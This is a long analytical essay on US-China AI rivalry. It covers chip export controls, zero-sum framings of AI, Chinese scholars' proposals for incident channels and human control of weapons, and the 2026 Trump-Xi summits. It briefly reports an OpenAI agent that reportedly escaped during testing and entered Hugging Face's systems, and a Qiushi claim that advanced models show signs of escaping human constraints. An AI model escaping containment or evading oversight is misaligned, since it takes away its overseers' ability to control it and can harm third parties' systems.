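Some Americans defend the controls as a way to buy time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) argues that the United States has a limited window in which to slow Chinese innovation, rebuild its own industries and organise its allies. This is almost exactly what the Chinese scholars mean by preventive containment, although the institute is a think tank and does not speak for the government.

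To illustrate what such a delay might be worth, suppose the leading economy has a size of 100 and grows at 2 per cent a year, while its rival has a size of 70 and grows at 5 per cent. The rival catches up after a little more than 12 years. If controls reduce the rival's growth to 4 per cent and the leader's to 1.7 per cent, catching up takes about 16 years. The leader gains almost four years, but its economy is then nearly 5 per cent smaller than it would have been without the controls. The delay is worth that loss only if the leader uses the time well, which is why Wang Honggang and Jiang's advice about fixing domestic problems matters even to supporters of containment.

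Chinese forecasts about America's allies have been less accurate so far. Qin Yubin and Jiang Tianjiao (2023), in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争*, thought that a technology coalition against China lacked a realistic basis. Two Chinese economists, in *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China’s Countermeasures*, expected disputes with allies over the speed and scope of American policy to hinder it. Yet Qiu's 2023 article already listed considerable cooperation. The European Commission had urged governments to assess risky 5G suppliers, Britain had decided to stop using Huawei equipment in its 5G network, and several British cities had ended "smart city" contracts with Chinese companies. The main semiconductor suppliers have also mostly sided with Washington.

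That cooperation has limits. The Netherlands and Japan do not yet match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, and Congress is considering bills to make them do so. The November rule also makes American chips harder to sell in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, even though Washington is asking them to adopt American AI. Cai thinks that Washington most fears a worldwide shift towards open models, and extra paperwork for American chips gives these countries another reason to consider Chinese suppliers. But Singapore's police helped American agents inspect Megaspeed, so at least one of the five countries was willing to help enforce the controls.

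### What a ruling power should do

None of these scholars gives a test for whether an American restriction is defensive. Cai and Wang Biye come closest when they say that American export controls were originally meant to protect military superiority and stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and object that Washington now uses them against potential competitors too. This suggests that they could accept narrow controls on weapons technology. The American strategy they call "defensive" consists of research funding, science education and visas for engineers rather than export controls. Even there, they accuse Washington of draining other countries of talent.

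China has broad export controls of its own, which makes it harder to condemn all such controls. Beijing's draft catalogue restricts exports of some AI models to all buyers, and Cai told Guancha.cn that cooperation does not mean opening core technologies without limit. A Chinese scholar could still object that China is controlling its own technology, while Washington also tries to control what Dutch and Japanese companies sell. That distinction is reasonable, but China's 2025 rare earth controls also covered some goods outside its borders.

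The structural explanation excuses Washington more than Cai and Wang Biye seem to intend. If ruling powers generally try to hold back rivals that might overtake them, American policy follows from America's position, and China would probably do the same in its place. Gilpin's theory even makes containment look moderate, since it is far less destructive than a preventive war, and Levy's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Wang Jisi put the chance of a military conflict between the two countries within ten years at 30 per cent. An American official who believed that would have a strong reason to keep the best chips from the Chinese army.

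Wang Honggang and Jiang argue that as China becomes more resilient, American pressure will achieve less, which should make relations more stable. This may be right in the long run, but China's growing resilience also gives Washington a reason to press hard while pressure still works.

Chinese assurances are unlikely to remove the preventive motive. Wang Honggang and Jiang praise Beijing for patiently explaining that it does not intend to challenge or replace the United States. But an American who believes this can still worry about what a stronger China would want under a later leader, because no government can bind its successors. Wang Jisi acknowledges the difficulty, saying the two countries can settle disagreements about facts, such as China's growth rate, far more easily than those about intentions.

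In Yan's moral realism, strength depends on leadership and on winning followers, so a ruling power should instead reform at home and keep its allies' trust. It could still restrict exports of military technology, especially where its allies agreed, but it would lose more than it gained by forcing controls on them.

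## Which parts of the AI contest are treated as zero-sum

Washington justifies keeping its best chips from China on the assumption that a Chinese gain in AI is an American loss. Chinese scholars often reject this as zero-sum thinking, but many also describe AI as a contest China has to win. Both views can be right because they often concern different parts of that contest.

### One advance, three results

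A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose an American laboratory builds a model that does much of an engineer's work cheaply. The numbers below are invented and use the same units for wealth and accident damage.

| What changes | United States | China | Total | Kind of contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in AI | +1 | −1 | 0 | Zero-sum |
| Wealth | +6 | +3 | +9 | Positive-sum |
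| A serious accident, if one happens | −50 | −50 | −100 | Negative-sum |

The United States can rise a step in rank only if China falls one. But a new American AI model makes both countries richer, because Chinese companies buy it or learn from it. If the model escapes control and damages banks and power grids everywhere, both countries lose.

How a government sees the American advance depends on how much it values rank. If Beijing thinks a step in rank is worth 4 units of wealth, the advance leaves China 1 unit worse off overall, even though China is 3 units richer. The contest is still not zero-sum, because the United States, if it values rank equally, is 10 units better off.

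Concern for rank also makes governments accept a higher risk of an accident. The two countries together should want the model only if the chance of an accident is below 9 per cent, but the United States alone, counting its 10 units, would go ahead at any chance below 20 per cent.

Boris Babic (2026), writing in Fortune China, objects to the phrase "AI race" on similar grounds. Babic thinks it fits only when two sides want a resource that they cannot share and neither can keep the other from getting, so that everything depends on who gets it first. Advanced chips meet the first condition, since a chip in Texas cannot also run in Shanghai. They fail the second because Washington can block their sale. An open-weight model fails the first, because anyone can copy it without taking it from its developer. Cai told Guancha.cn that the contest is moving from scarcity to diffusion, so how quickly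 and widely AI is adopted matters as well as who has the best model.

### Claims about rank

The clearest zero-sum claims are about military power. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian writes that neither side is likely to make concessions over military AI and calls the result "a classic zero-sum dynamic". If one army gets better at finding targets, the other's forces become easier to hit.

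Qi also warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", because faster weapons leave commanders less time to stop an incident from spreading. The same weapons therefore belong in both the first and third rows of the table. Qi considers the situation worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each country wants to use AI to shift the balance in its own favour, not just preserve what it has.

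Chinese leaders also care about their country's rank in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed to "win the advantage", according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025).

Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, goes further, warning that China must not lose and that a decline in its power could even change its leverage over Taiwan (Zhou 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*). The loser of a knockout game is eliminated, so this is the most extreme form of the claim about rank.

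Huang had earlier favoured a different response to the high stakes. In the essay discussed in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang thought the outcome of the AI contest would decide whether the world had "universal values" or "plural civilisations", but considered huge state spending on basic research uneconomic. Huang wanted China to use its strength in scaling up and selling applications instead. By July 2026 Huang wanted an overhaul of the whole innovation system, which suggests less confidence that applications would be enough.

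### Yan in New Delhi: no G2, but a G0

Yan applied similar reasoning to world leadership in a lecture in New Delhi on 24 February 2026. According to StratNews Global, he rejected Trump's talk of a "G2", saying that the relationship between the United States and China was competitive rather than cooperative. He asked how they could lead together if the United States and the Soviet Union could not. He expected the next decade to bring a "G0", an order without leaders, because no single country has the resources, ability and will to lead.

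According to ThePrint's *There can never be a 'G2' with US & China* (2026), Yan repeated his view that technology rather than ideology drives the present conflict. Neither power will help the other lead in the fields that decide which is stronger, and neither is strong enough to lead alone.

Yan also told the audience that "G-2 means bipolarity", which is confusing because he rejects the G2 but has long called the world bipolar.

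The Soviet precedent supports Yan's argument less than it appears to. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow worked out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together and pressed other states to sign it. They remained rivals but led jointly on one shared danger. Yan assumes something similar when he forecasts that China and the United States will make rules for AGI.

There are early signs of cooperation on AI. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments have held an AI dialogue and made it a formal bilateral mechanism. Sun Chenghao argues that working together on AI governance would not amount to a G2, since it would only reflect the responsibilities that come with the two countries' abilities. These talks are not yet joint leadership, so Yan may still be right about the world order in general, but rivalry over AI does not rule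 out joint leadership on AI accidents.

Yan also explained in the lecture why governments might turn down gains in wealth. He said that "economic security" was mainly an academic idea before Trump but now guides policy, as countries buy less from abroad to avoid depending on others. He expects this to spread. Even so, the India International Centre's abstract, *Trump’s Challenge to the Global Order* (2026), places the competition mainly in East Asia, which Yan thinks will probably stay relatively peaceful.

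### Di's land grab

Di Dongsheng's 2025 essay is about winning customers. He divides the competition into computing power, algorithms and data, and thinks data and cash flow may ultimately decide it. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he argues that whichever country's AI can use their data and earn money from them will improve faster.

Di therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get these countries to adopt Chinese products such as driverless cars, household robots, surgical systems and even military systems. The Chinese phrase for his "land-grabbing" approach, 跑马圈地, evokes riders racing to enclose land, a zero-sum contest because any land one rider takes is lost to the others.

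The image suits some of Di's products, such as surgical robots, because a hospital that has trained its surgeons on a Chinese robot is unlikely to buy an American one as well. It suits open models badly, because a ministry can keep a Chinese model and an American one on the same machines. The ministry can also download a free model without sending any data or money to China. Di's free models could win China goodwill and influence, but they would not by themselves supply the data and money he thinks decide the contest.

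Competing for foreign AI markets could also leave both powers worse off. If the profits from a market are worth 15 units and each government spends 10 to win it, together they lose 5, while the customers get cheap AI.

Wang Yuanfeng describes the same open-source policy in much friendlier terms. In Wang's account, American companies treat data as "new oil" and keep their models closed to win alone, while China treats data as "water" and shares its models so others can benefit. Di says outright that Chinese open models thwart American hopes of a monopoly. Wang writes about wealth and Di mainly about rank, and a free model affects both because it saves users money and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

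Di's strategy depends on his doubts about superintelligence. He compares American laboratories to Daoists seeking immortality, because the laboratories expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and surpass the best experts in every field. He says Chinese AI is more like a skilled craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. He thinks the dream of superintelligence mainly comforts an American industry under pressure from Chinese rivals.

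The events of 2026 are strong evidence against this picture. Di reported that some companies found AI coding less efficient than programmers working by hand. But in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and withheld it from general release because of the danger. Nobody has shown that AI will surpass people at everything, but Anthropic would not have needed such precautions if advanced AI were only a comforting dream.

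The contrast between the two countries has also weakened. Xiao Qian noted in Foreign Policy in August 2026 that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu now discuss AGI in public. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November of an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival. The warning suggests that the people who published it do not see superintelligence as an American fantasy.

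Di's account of Chinese policy is better supported. Chan (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University likewise contrasts an American path centred on models with a Chinese one that builds AI into industry and public services. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it does Silicon Valley.

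Di also predicted that an AI investment bubble would burst between 2026 and 2030. It is too early to judge this, but a crash would not prove him right about the technology. He compares the boom to the dot-com bubble, and the internet transformed the world economy after that bubble burst.

### Writers who reject the race

Xiao is the most persistent critic of the race metaphor and makes three objections to it in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay CISS published in May 2026. First, AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source communities that cross borders, so a zero-sum view threatens the basis of innovation. Second, racing rewards speed, which makes laboratories and governments less willing to share information about risks. Third, officials who believe that any gain for one side is a loss for the other will see even the other side's precautions as hostile.

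The first objection is about wealth and the second about accidents. The third explains how people come to treat both as if they were questions of rank. None of the three shows that rank is unimportant, and Xiao doesn't claim so. Xiao writes that reframing the relationship "does not require abandoning competition", and says elsewhere that no major power wants to fall behind.

In August, Xiao published a second article with almost the same title, *Beyond the AI race* (2026), in China Daily, a state newspaper. Xiao calls the question of who is winning important but "increasingly incomplete", and proposes also judging AI by whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. But the article opens with evidence that China has become one of the leading AI powers. Xiao then contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset, controlled through export rules and alliances, with China's vision of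 AI as a global public good. Xiao evidently wants other countries to prefer China's vision, so China would still be competing, both for followers and for better models.

Xiao still made this argument in the August article, after Kimi K3 had convinced many people that China was catching up. That is some evidence that the argument doesn't just reflect a second-place country's interest in getting the leader to stop racing. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese writers still made the argument with China clearly ahead.

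Xiao is less convincing about how the race began. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao says the two countries' path in AI was once "not inherently zero-sum" and attributes the change mostly to Washington's decision to treat AI as a national security matter. Researchers from the two countries did work together closely in those years. But Xi was already talking about winning the initiative in 2018, so Beijing also cared about its rank before the US chip controls.

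Other critics of the race have the same concern. Shen and Dong (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, call for healthy competition and practical cooperation, but they also say that seizing AI's opportunities directly determines a country's place in future global competition. They describe the two countries in their title as now "running side by side". Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, takes the competition for granted when asking whether the leading powers can compete without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation.

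Chen, Chen and Huang, in *The AI Superpower Rivalry*, come closer to questioning whether countries can be ranked at all. They expect many specialised systems rather than one dominant design. If they are right, the United States could lead in some kinds of AI and China in others, with no overall first place. This is a real objection to the race metaphor, although it would be much weaker if one general system became better than all the specialised ones.

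### Why AI is a poor Manhattan Project

Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, criticises the US government's comparison of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Trump launched the mission in November 2025. It combines federal scientific data, government supercomputers and automated laboratories to speed up research with AI.

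Li (2025), in *America’s Genesis Mission*, gives two main reasons why the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails. First, the Manhattan Project had a single goal in a world at war, whereas technology, talent and capital now move freely and no country can monopolise them. Second, the bomb was one breakthrough, reached by concentrating resources on known physical and engineering problems, while AI improves through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and becomes valuable as many industries adopt it. Li cites Chinese progress despite the chip restrictions as evidence that a central programme cannot control where discoveries happen.

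This is a good argument against expecting one decisive moment. The history of the atomic bomb strengthens it, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. But talent and capital move less freely than Li suggests, because both governments now restrict them. Li also accepts that there is a contest, which he calls a "protracted war" rather than a sprint, and one side could still lose it.

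Li sounded more alarmed six months later. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), he wrote that models like Mythos give the leaders "a near-monopolistic form of digital sovereignty". Anthropic had given access to Mythos to the American and British governments and to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google, a group Li called an exclusive club. He concluded that independent technology was a matter of China's fundamental national interests, and in the same article condemned the West's zero-sum thinking.

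The two articles are hard to reconcile unless a monopoly is possible but temporary. Events support that reading, because Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use within days of the second article, and Kimi K3 later came close to the frontier. Still, even a brief monopoly on a tool for breaking into banks and power grids could matter a great deal in a crisis.

### If a lead in AGI proved permanent

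Most of these writers assume that the country that is behind can catch up. That assumption would fail if the first AGI improved itself so quickly that no rival ever caught up. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that the advantage of being first would be almost permanent, and fatal for the loser. Both governments might then launch systems they knew to be unsafe because each feared the other's more, a situation the commentary calls the "suicide region".

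The payoff table shows how this could happen. If Washington values a permanent lead at 40 units instead of 4, it will accept any chance of an accident below 92 per cent. If it also expects China to build an equally dangerous system first, even a higher risk is no reason to stop, because it would face the same risk whether or not it stopped.

A permanent lead would also change the second row. As long as China can catch up, it can expect to share in the wealth from an American advance by learning from it or building a substitute. If China could never catch up, its share would depend on what the United States chose to sell. A government that feared this would have good reason to treat the whole contest as a contest for rank.

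CNAS doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a worthwhile cost, which may not always be possible. That seems right for the first few years, since building factories takes time even with a better model. But CNAS also advises Washington to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which shows that even sceptics take the possibility of dominance seriously.

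Di's strategy would suffer most, because China could spend years selling at a loss to win customers, only for an American AGI to make its products obsolete. Di knows the danger, since he describes the American hope of crushing less advanced rivals this way, but his only answer is to doubt that the breakthrough will come. His best defence would be CNAS's point that turning AGI into power may take a long time, in which case Chinese robots and hospital systems already in use abroad would still be worth something.

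Yan's G0 and the second pole would also disappear, because one country would then have the resources to lead alone. His moral realism suggests that this country would still need willing followers, but that would not reassure Beijing much if the leader could manage without them. Cai's symbiotic rivalry has the same limit, because it restrains the two powers only while each needs what the other supplies.

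Xiao advises separating the management of risks from the competition over capabilities. That separation would be very hard to maintain if one side could gain a lasting lead, a possibility that neither of the two "Beyond the AI Race" articles considers. A laboratory that paused for safety tests might then lose everything its government cared about. Xiao could reply that an AGI that escaped control would harm the winner too, so being first would be worthless. This reply is strong only if both governments think such an accident is likely, rather than trusting their own engineers to prevent it.

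The danger could also come before anyone had won the AI contest. Qi, too, thinks a government might use its nuclear weapons early if it feared that AI would let its rival destroy them.

Repeated evidence that followers catch up would reduce the fear of a permanent lead, so Kimi K3 may have made Beijing feel safer even as it alarmed Washington. American chip controls increase Beijing's fear of falling permanently behind.

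## Proposals for rules and dialogue between the two powers

Several scholars who expect the rivalry to last also think the two governments can agree on limits to it. Yan thinks that by 2035 competition may be fiercer in cyberspace than in the physical world, and that the two powers may have agreed on norms to stop a cyberattack from leading to armed conflict, as well as norms for developing and using AI and AGI. Yan sees four kinds of danger in AGI: misuse, mistakes, structural risks, and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

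He thinks the two governments would negotiate mainly with each other, then offer the result to the world as a model and seek wider support. He compares this to how the United States and the Soviet Union promoted nuclear non-proliferation.

### The non-proliferation model

Despite their rivalry, Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, during the Vietnam War. Under the final treaty, the two superpowers kept their arsenals, while states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, those states got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

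The treaty therefore mostly restrained other countries. A similar bargain on AI would let China and the United States keep the most powerful systems while everyone else did without them, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's offer of AI as a global public good. Beijing itself long attacked the treaty as a way to protect the superpowers' monopoly, and did not join until 1992. Brazil, which Yan expects to become China's firmest supporter, did not join until 1998.

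AI rules would also be harder to verify than nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, and making bomb material takes large plants. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the 1991 Gulf War. A trained AI model fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, which are difficult to hide, but the count would not show what the chips were computing. In the June 2026 papers from Tsinghua's CISS, Qi adds that armies embed AI at many points in systems that people and machines run together. A rule about who gives the final order to use a weapon would not cover most of these points.

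Private companies also make rules and dialogue harder because they build the best AI models, whereas in the 1960s the two governments controlled their own weapons programmes and could speak for them. In a Foreign Policy article of 31 August 2026, Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge, while governments have the power to make policy and handle crises. An official who promises to report a dangerous malfunction depends on a company to notice and admit it.

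The nuclear analogy is weakest on how quickly others can copy the technology. Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1968, 23 years after the first American test. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty in 1961, and negotiators finished it six and a half years later. If followers can match a new AI capability within a year, a treaty that took as long would arrive more than five years after the capability had spread. Open-weight models also cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

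Copying does much less damage to rules about how governments use AI than to rules about its development. A promise that a person must approve any nuclear launch is just as useful after a model leaks as before. Yan's forecast covers both the development and the "application" of AI, and the part about application is much more likely to come true. Most of the detailed Chinese proposals are also about use, or about what the two governments should tell each other.

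### What the scholars propose

The most detailed plans come from Xiao's August article and from the CISS papers by Xiao and colleagues. In the CISS papers, Sun Chenghao writes about nuclear weapons, Qi Haotian about military incidents, and Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, about disinformation. Zhao Minghao (2026) offers a looser framework in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, recommending "gradual, pragmatic, and modular" talks.

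The scholars seldom say who would check each side's compliance, so most of the third column below is inferred from how each measure would work.

| Proposal | What the two sides would exchange or limit | Who could check | Why a rival might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao's "negative lists" | Unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities | The victim, by tracing an attack | It wants its own power grid left alone |
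| Xiao's technical working group | Experience of testing models, reporting incidents and classifying risks | Experts, by repeating tests on public models | It learns to make its own models safer |
| Qi's incident channel | Basic facts about an AI failure | The other side, from its own monitoring | It could suffer retaliation for an accident |
| Sun's wider rule on human control | Machines deciding to use nuclear or other strategic weapons | Nobody outside the country | No leader wants software to start a war |
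| Dong's disinformation measures | A few hours' consultation, and labels showing where a video came from | Anyone whose software can read the labels | Either side could be the victim |
| Zhao's modular talks | Views on AI in nuclear command and on biosecurity | Not specified | Trouble in one area need not end talks in another |

Xiao uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, because neither government wants such groups to have powerful AI. The two governments could name kinds of infrastructure to protect, draw up the voluntary negative lists and work together against fraud. For malfunctions, Xiao wants the technical group to meet regularly and compare how each country tests models before release. The systemic risks are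 the effects of AI on children, jobs and education, which Xiao considers the least politically sensitive subject. This is probably true, mainly because one country's failure to retrain its workers does not endanger the other.

The negative lists would matter more and would be harder for governments to keep. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. A state can hide its role by using criminal groups, and tracing an attack takes time. Governments would be most likely to respect the lists for targets that each side fears losing and has little to gain from attacking in peacetime, such as hospitals.

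Xiao has changed position on how much trust such cooperation needs. In March, Xiao wrote that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, while Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a precondition, and proposed exchanging accident reports and safety principles without waiting for trust to develop. In August, Xiao thought meaningful progress in official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and suggested that the two sides avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. The March approach is harder to disrupt, because if talks depend on a calm political climate, an official who dislikes them can stop them with a well-timed sanction.

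### Reporting an accident to a rival

Qi wants the incident channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether it was local or spreading, and whether someone had faked it. It would not settle blame or solve a crisis. The side making contact would fill in a short template stating when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender was about who caused it, any signs of deception, and what the sender had done to contain it.

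An example with invented numbers shows why the template matters. Suppose that of 100 alarming AI failures, 90 are accidents and 10 are attacks. The government responsible calls to report 80 per cent of its accidents, and an attacker calls to pass off half of its attacks as accidents. The other side then receives 77 calls, 5 of which conceal an attack. The chance that a failure was an attack falls from 10 per cent to about 6 if there is a call, and rises to about 22 if there is none. But if attackers always called, the chance after a call would be 12 per cent, and the call would not reassure the other side. The channel works only if lying is harder than telling the truth. A list of specific facts helps make lying harder, because the other side can compare some of them with what it sees on its own networks.

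Xiao would start more modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis mechanism. As an example of why countries need to cooperate, Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and got into Hugging Face's systems. A Chinese open-source model from Zhipu helped contain it. The case is better evidence for the value of open models than for the need for diplomacy, since the defenders could use Zhipu's model without Beijing's help.

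Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, one important message from Khrushchev to Kennedy had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments first used the hotline formally in the Six-Day War of 1967, and again in 1971 and 1973. Dong thinks it more than once gave leaders a few hours when they did not have to react, though it settled no basic dispute.

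Dong wants the same few hours when a fake video sets off a crisis. But Dong also says that professional forensic checks take days or weeks, so they could not finish in time. Governments would have to rely mostly on the labels, which identify honest material better than forgeries because a forger can remove them. The hours would still be useful if one government could quickly prove that an event in the video never happened, for instance by showing that a ship was in port.

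### Extending human control

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun proposes building on this agreement instead of rushing into wider military talks. The two countries could invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and take it to the United Nations. Russia's commitment would add the most, because Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022.

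This is close to Yan's path from a bilateral agreement to a general rule. The Chinese version of Sun's paper goes further than the English one. The English version speaks of turning a bilateral understanding into a multilateral one, while the Chinese version calls for more inclusive multilateral norms with binding force (约束力). The Chinese version also suggests extending the principle to highly destructive conventional strategic weapons, where the English mentions only "other strategic systems".

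Sun thinks AI may have benefits in nuclear command systems and considers a complete ban there unrealistic. Instead, experts from both countries could break possible conflicts into steps, such as deploying a weapon or deciding to fire it, and agree on red lines for the steps where AI would be most dangerous. To check compliance, an outsider would need access to a country's most secret systems, which neither military would allow. Compliance would therefore depend on each leader's wish to keep control of their own weapons. That is a strong reason to comply in peacetime but a weaker one in a crisis, when a leader may fear that waiting for human approval will take too long.

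Zhao sorts technology into basic research, commercial uses and sensitive military uses. Under this division, a dispute over chip sales would not have to stop scientists from discussing biosecurity. This is sensible diplomacy, but one large model can belong to all three categories. Zhao also puts nuclear command among the first subjects for official talks, although it belongs to the most sensitive category. The choice is defensible because the two sides can start from their 2024 agreement.

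### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

Many of these ideas come from track-two dialogue. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. From then until official talks restarted in 2026, the two governments held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

After many meetings, each side has released project reports and three reports on the meaning of AI terms. Rules depend on shared definitions. If one army takes "human control" to mean that an officer approves each shot, and the other takes it to mean that an officer switched the weapon on, both can sign the same promise and behave differently.

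Qi says that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons would be an obvious candidate, though similar ideas were already common among arms control experts. Ideas from the talks could at least reach officials through CISS, which does research commissioned by China's foreign and science ministries. That closeness to government makes the talks more useful, but it also means the participants are less independent.

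According to Xiao, Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet directly, and they need to be able to talk without worrying that it will cause trouble for their employers or make later travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### The official talks of 2026

The second round of the Geneva talks never took place, because the dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to resume the dialogue. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

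China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September. This gave AI the attention of senior officials, but discussing safety alongside tariffs could also tempt either side to trade it for something else. At the White House later that week, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

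The summit nonetheless produced an agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups.

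The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list says "AI". The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in words, but it would matter if officials later had to decide whether a failure in an ordinary hospital system counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

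Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

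Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The news aggregator BigGo reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that on the same day Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

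The most important commitment became public only through Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

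Bessent's two phrases describe quite different rules. Warships already carry automatic guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Neither navy would accept a rule about "any" decision, because it would forbid this. A rule about "major" actions would allow it, along with a great deal else, unless the two sides defined "major". "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who spends an hour checking a target or one who presses a button after two seconds. If the negotiators used Sun's method of going through a conflict step by step, they would have to decide which of these meanings they intended.

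If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders went further than Sun had recommended by covering military decisions in general, not just nuclear weapons, but in less detail. The incident channel resembles the contact points that Xiao proposed less than a month before the September summit. The resemblance does not show that Xiao's proposal influenced the channel, because the comparison with the Cold War hotline was already common in Washington. Neither government has announced anything like the negative lists or Dong's labels.

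Events also went against Xiao's advice about sanctions. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. Leaders who want a summit can evidently tolerate new restrictions, but it is less clear whether engineers can discuss their models frankly under those conditions.

### Whether Beijing fears losing control

A November 2026 essay in Qiushi warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and said the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

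Before the essay appeared, Xi had made safety one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where he called for early warning and emergency response systems. The Party also has its own reason to worry, because it works hard to control information and organisations and would hardly welcome a system that nobody controls. At least some officials probably take the danger seriously.

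It is much less clear that they see it as a danger to manage with Washington. The most capable models are American, so a warning about them also supports restraining the country in the lead. Xiao complained in August that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. A government that feared losing control of AI within a few years would probably arrive with a list of requests.

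Jia Min (2026), a research fellow at the Shanghai Development Research Foundation, says in *Beijing’s new language for managing competition with the U.S.* that there is a considerable gap between what major powers write and what they do. Jia was thinking mainly of American strategy documents, but the same caution applies equally to Qiushi. Stronger evidence would be a decision that put China at a disadvantage, such as ordering Zhipu to delay its planned "fully self-training" model until outsiders had tested it.

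### Talks as positioning

Sceptics think both governments use the talks to improve their own positions. They can cite Bessent, who said in May that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails. He wanted to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan sees this as an ambition to compete over norms. It also notes that a protocol against non-state actors does not constrain the two states themselves.

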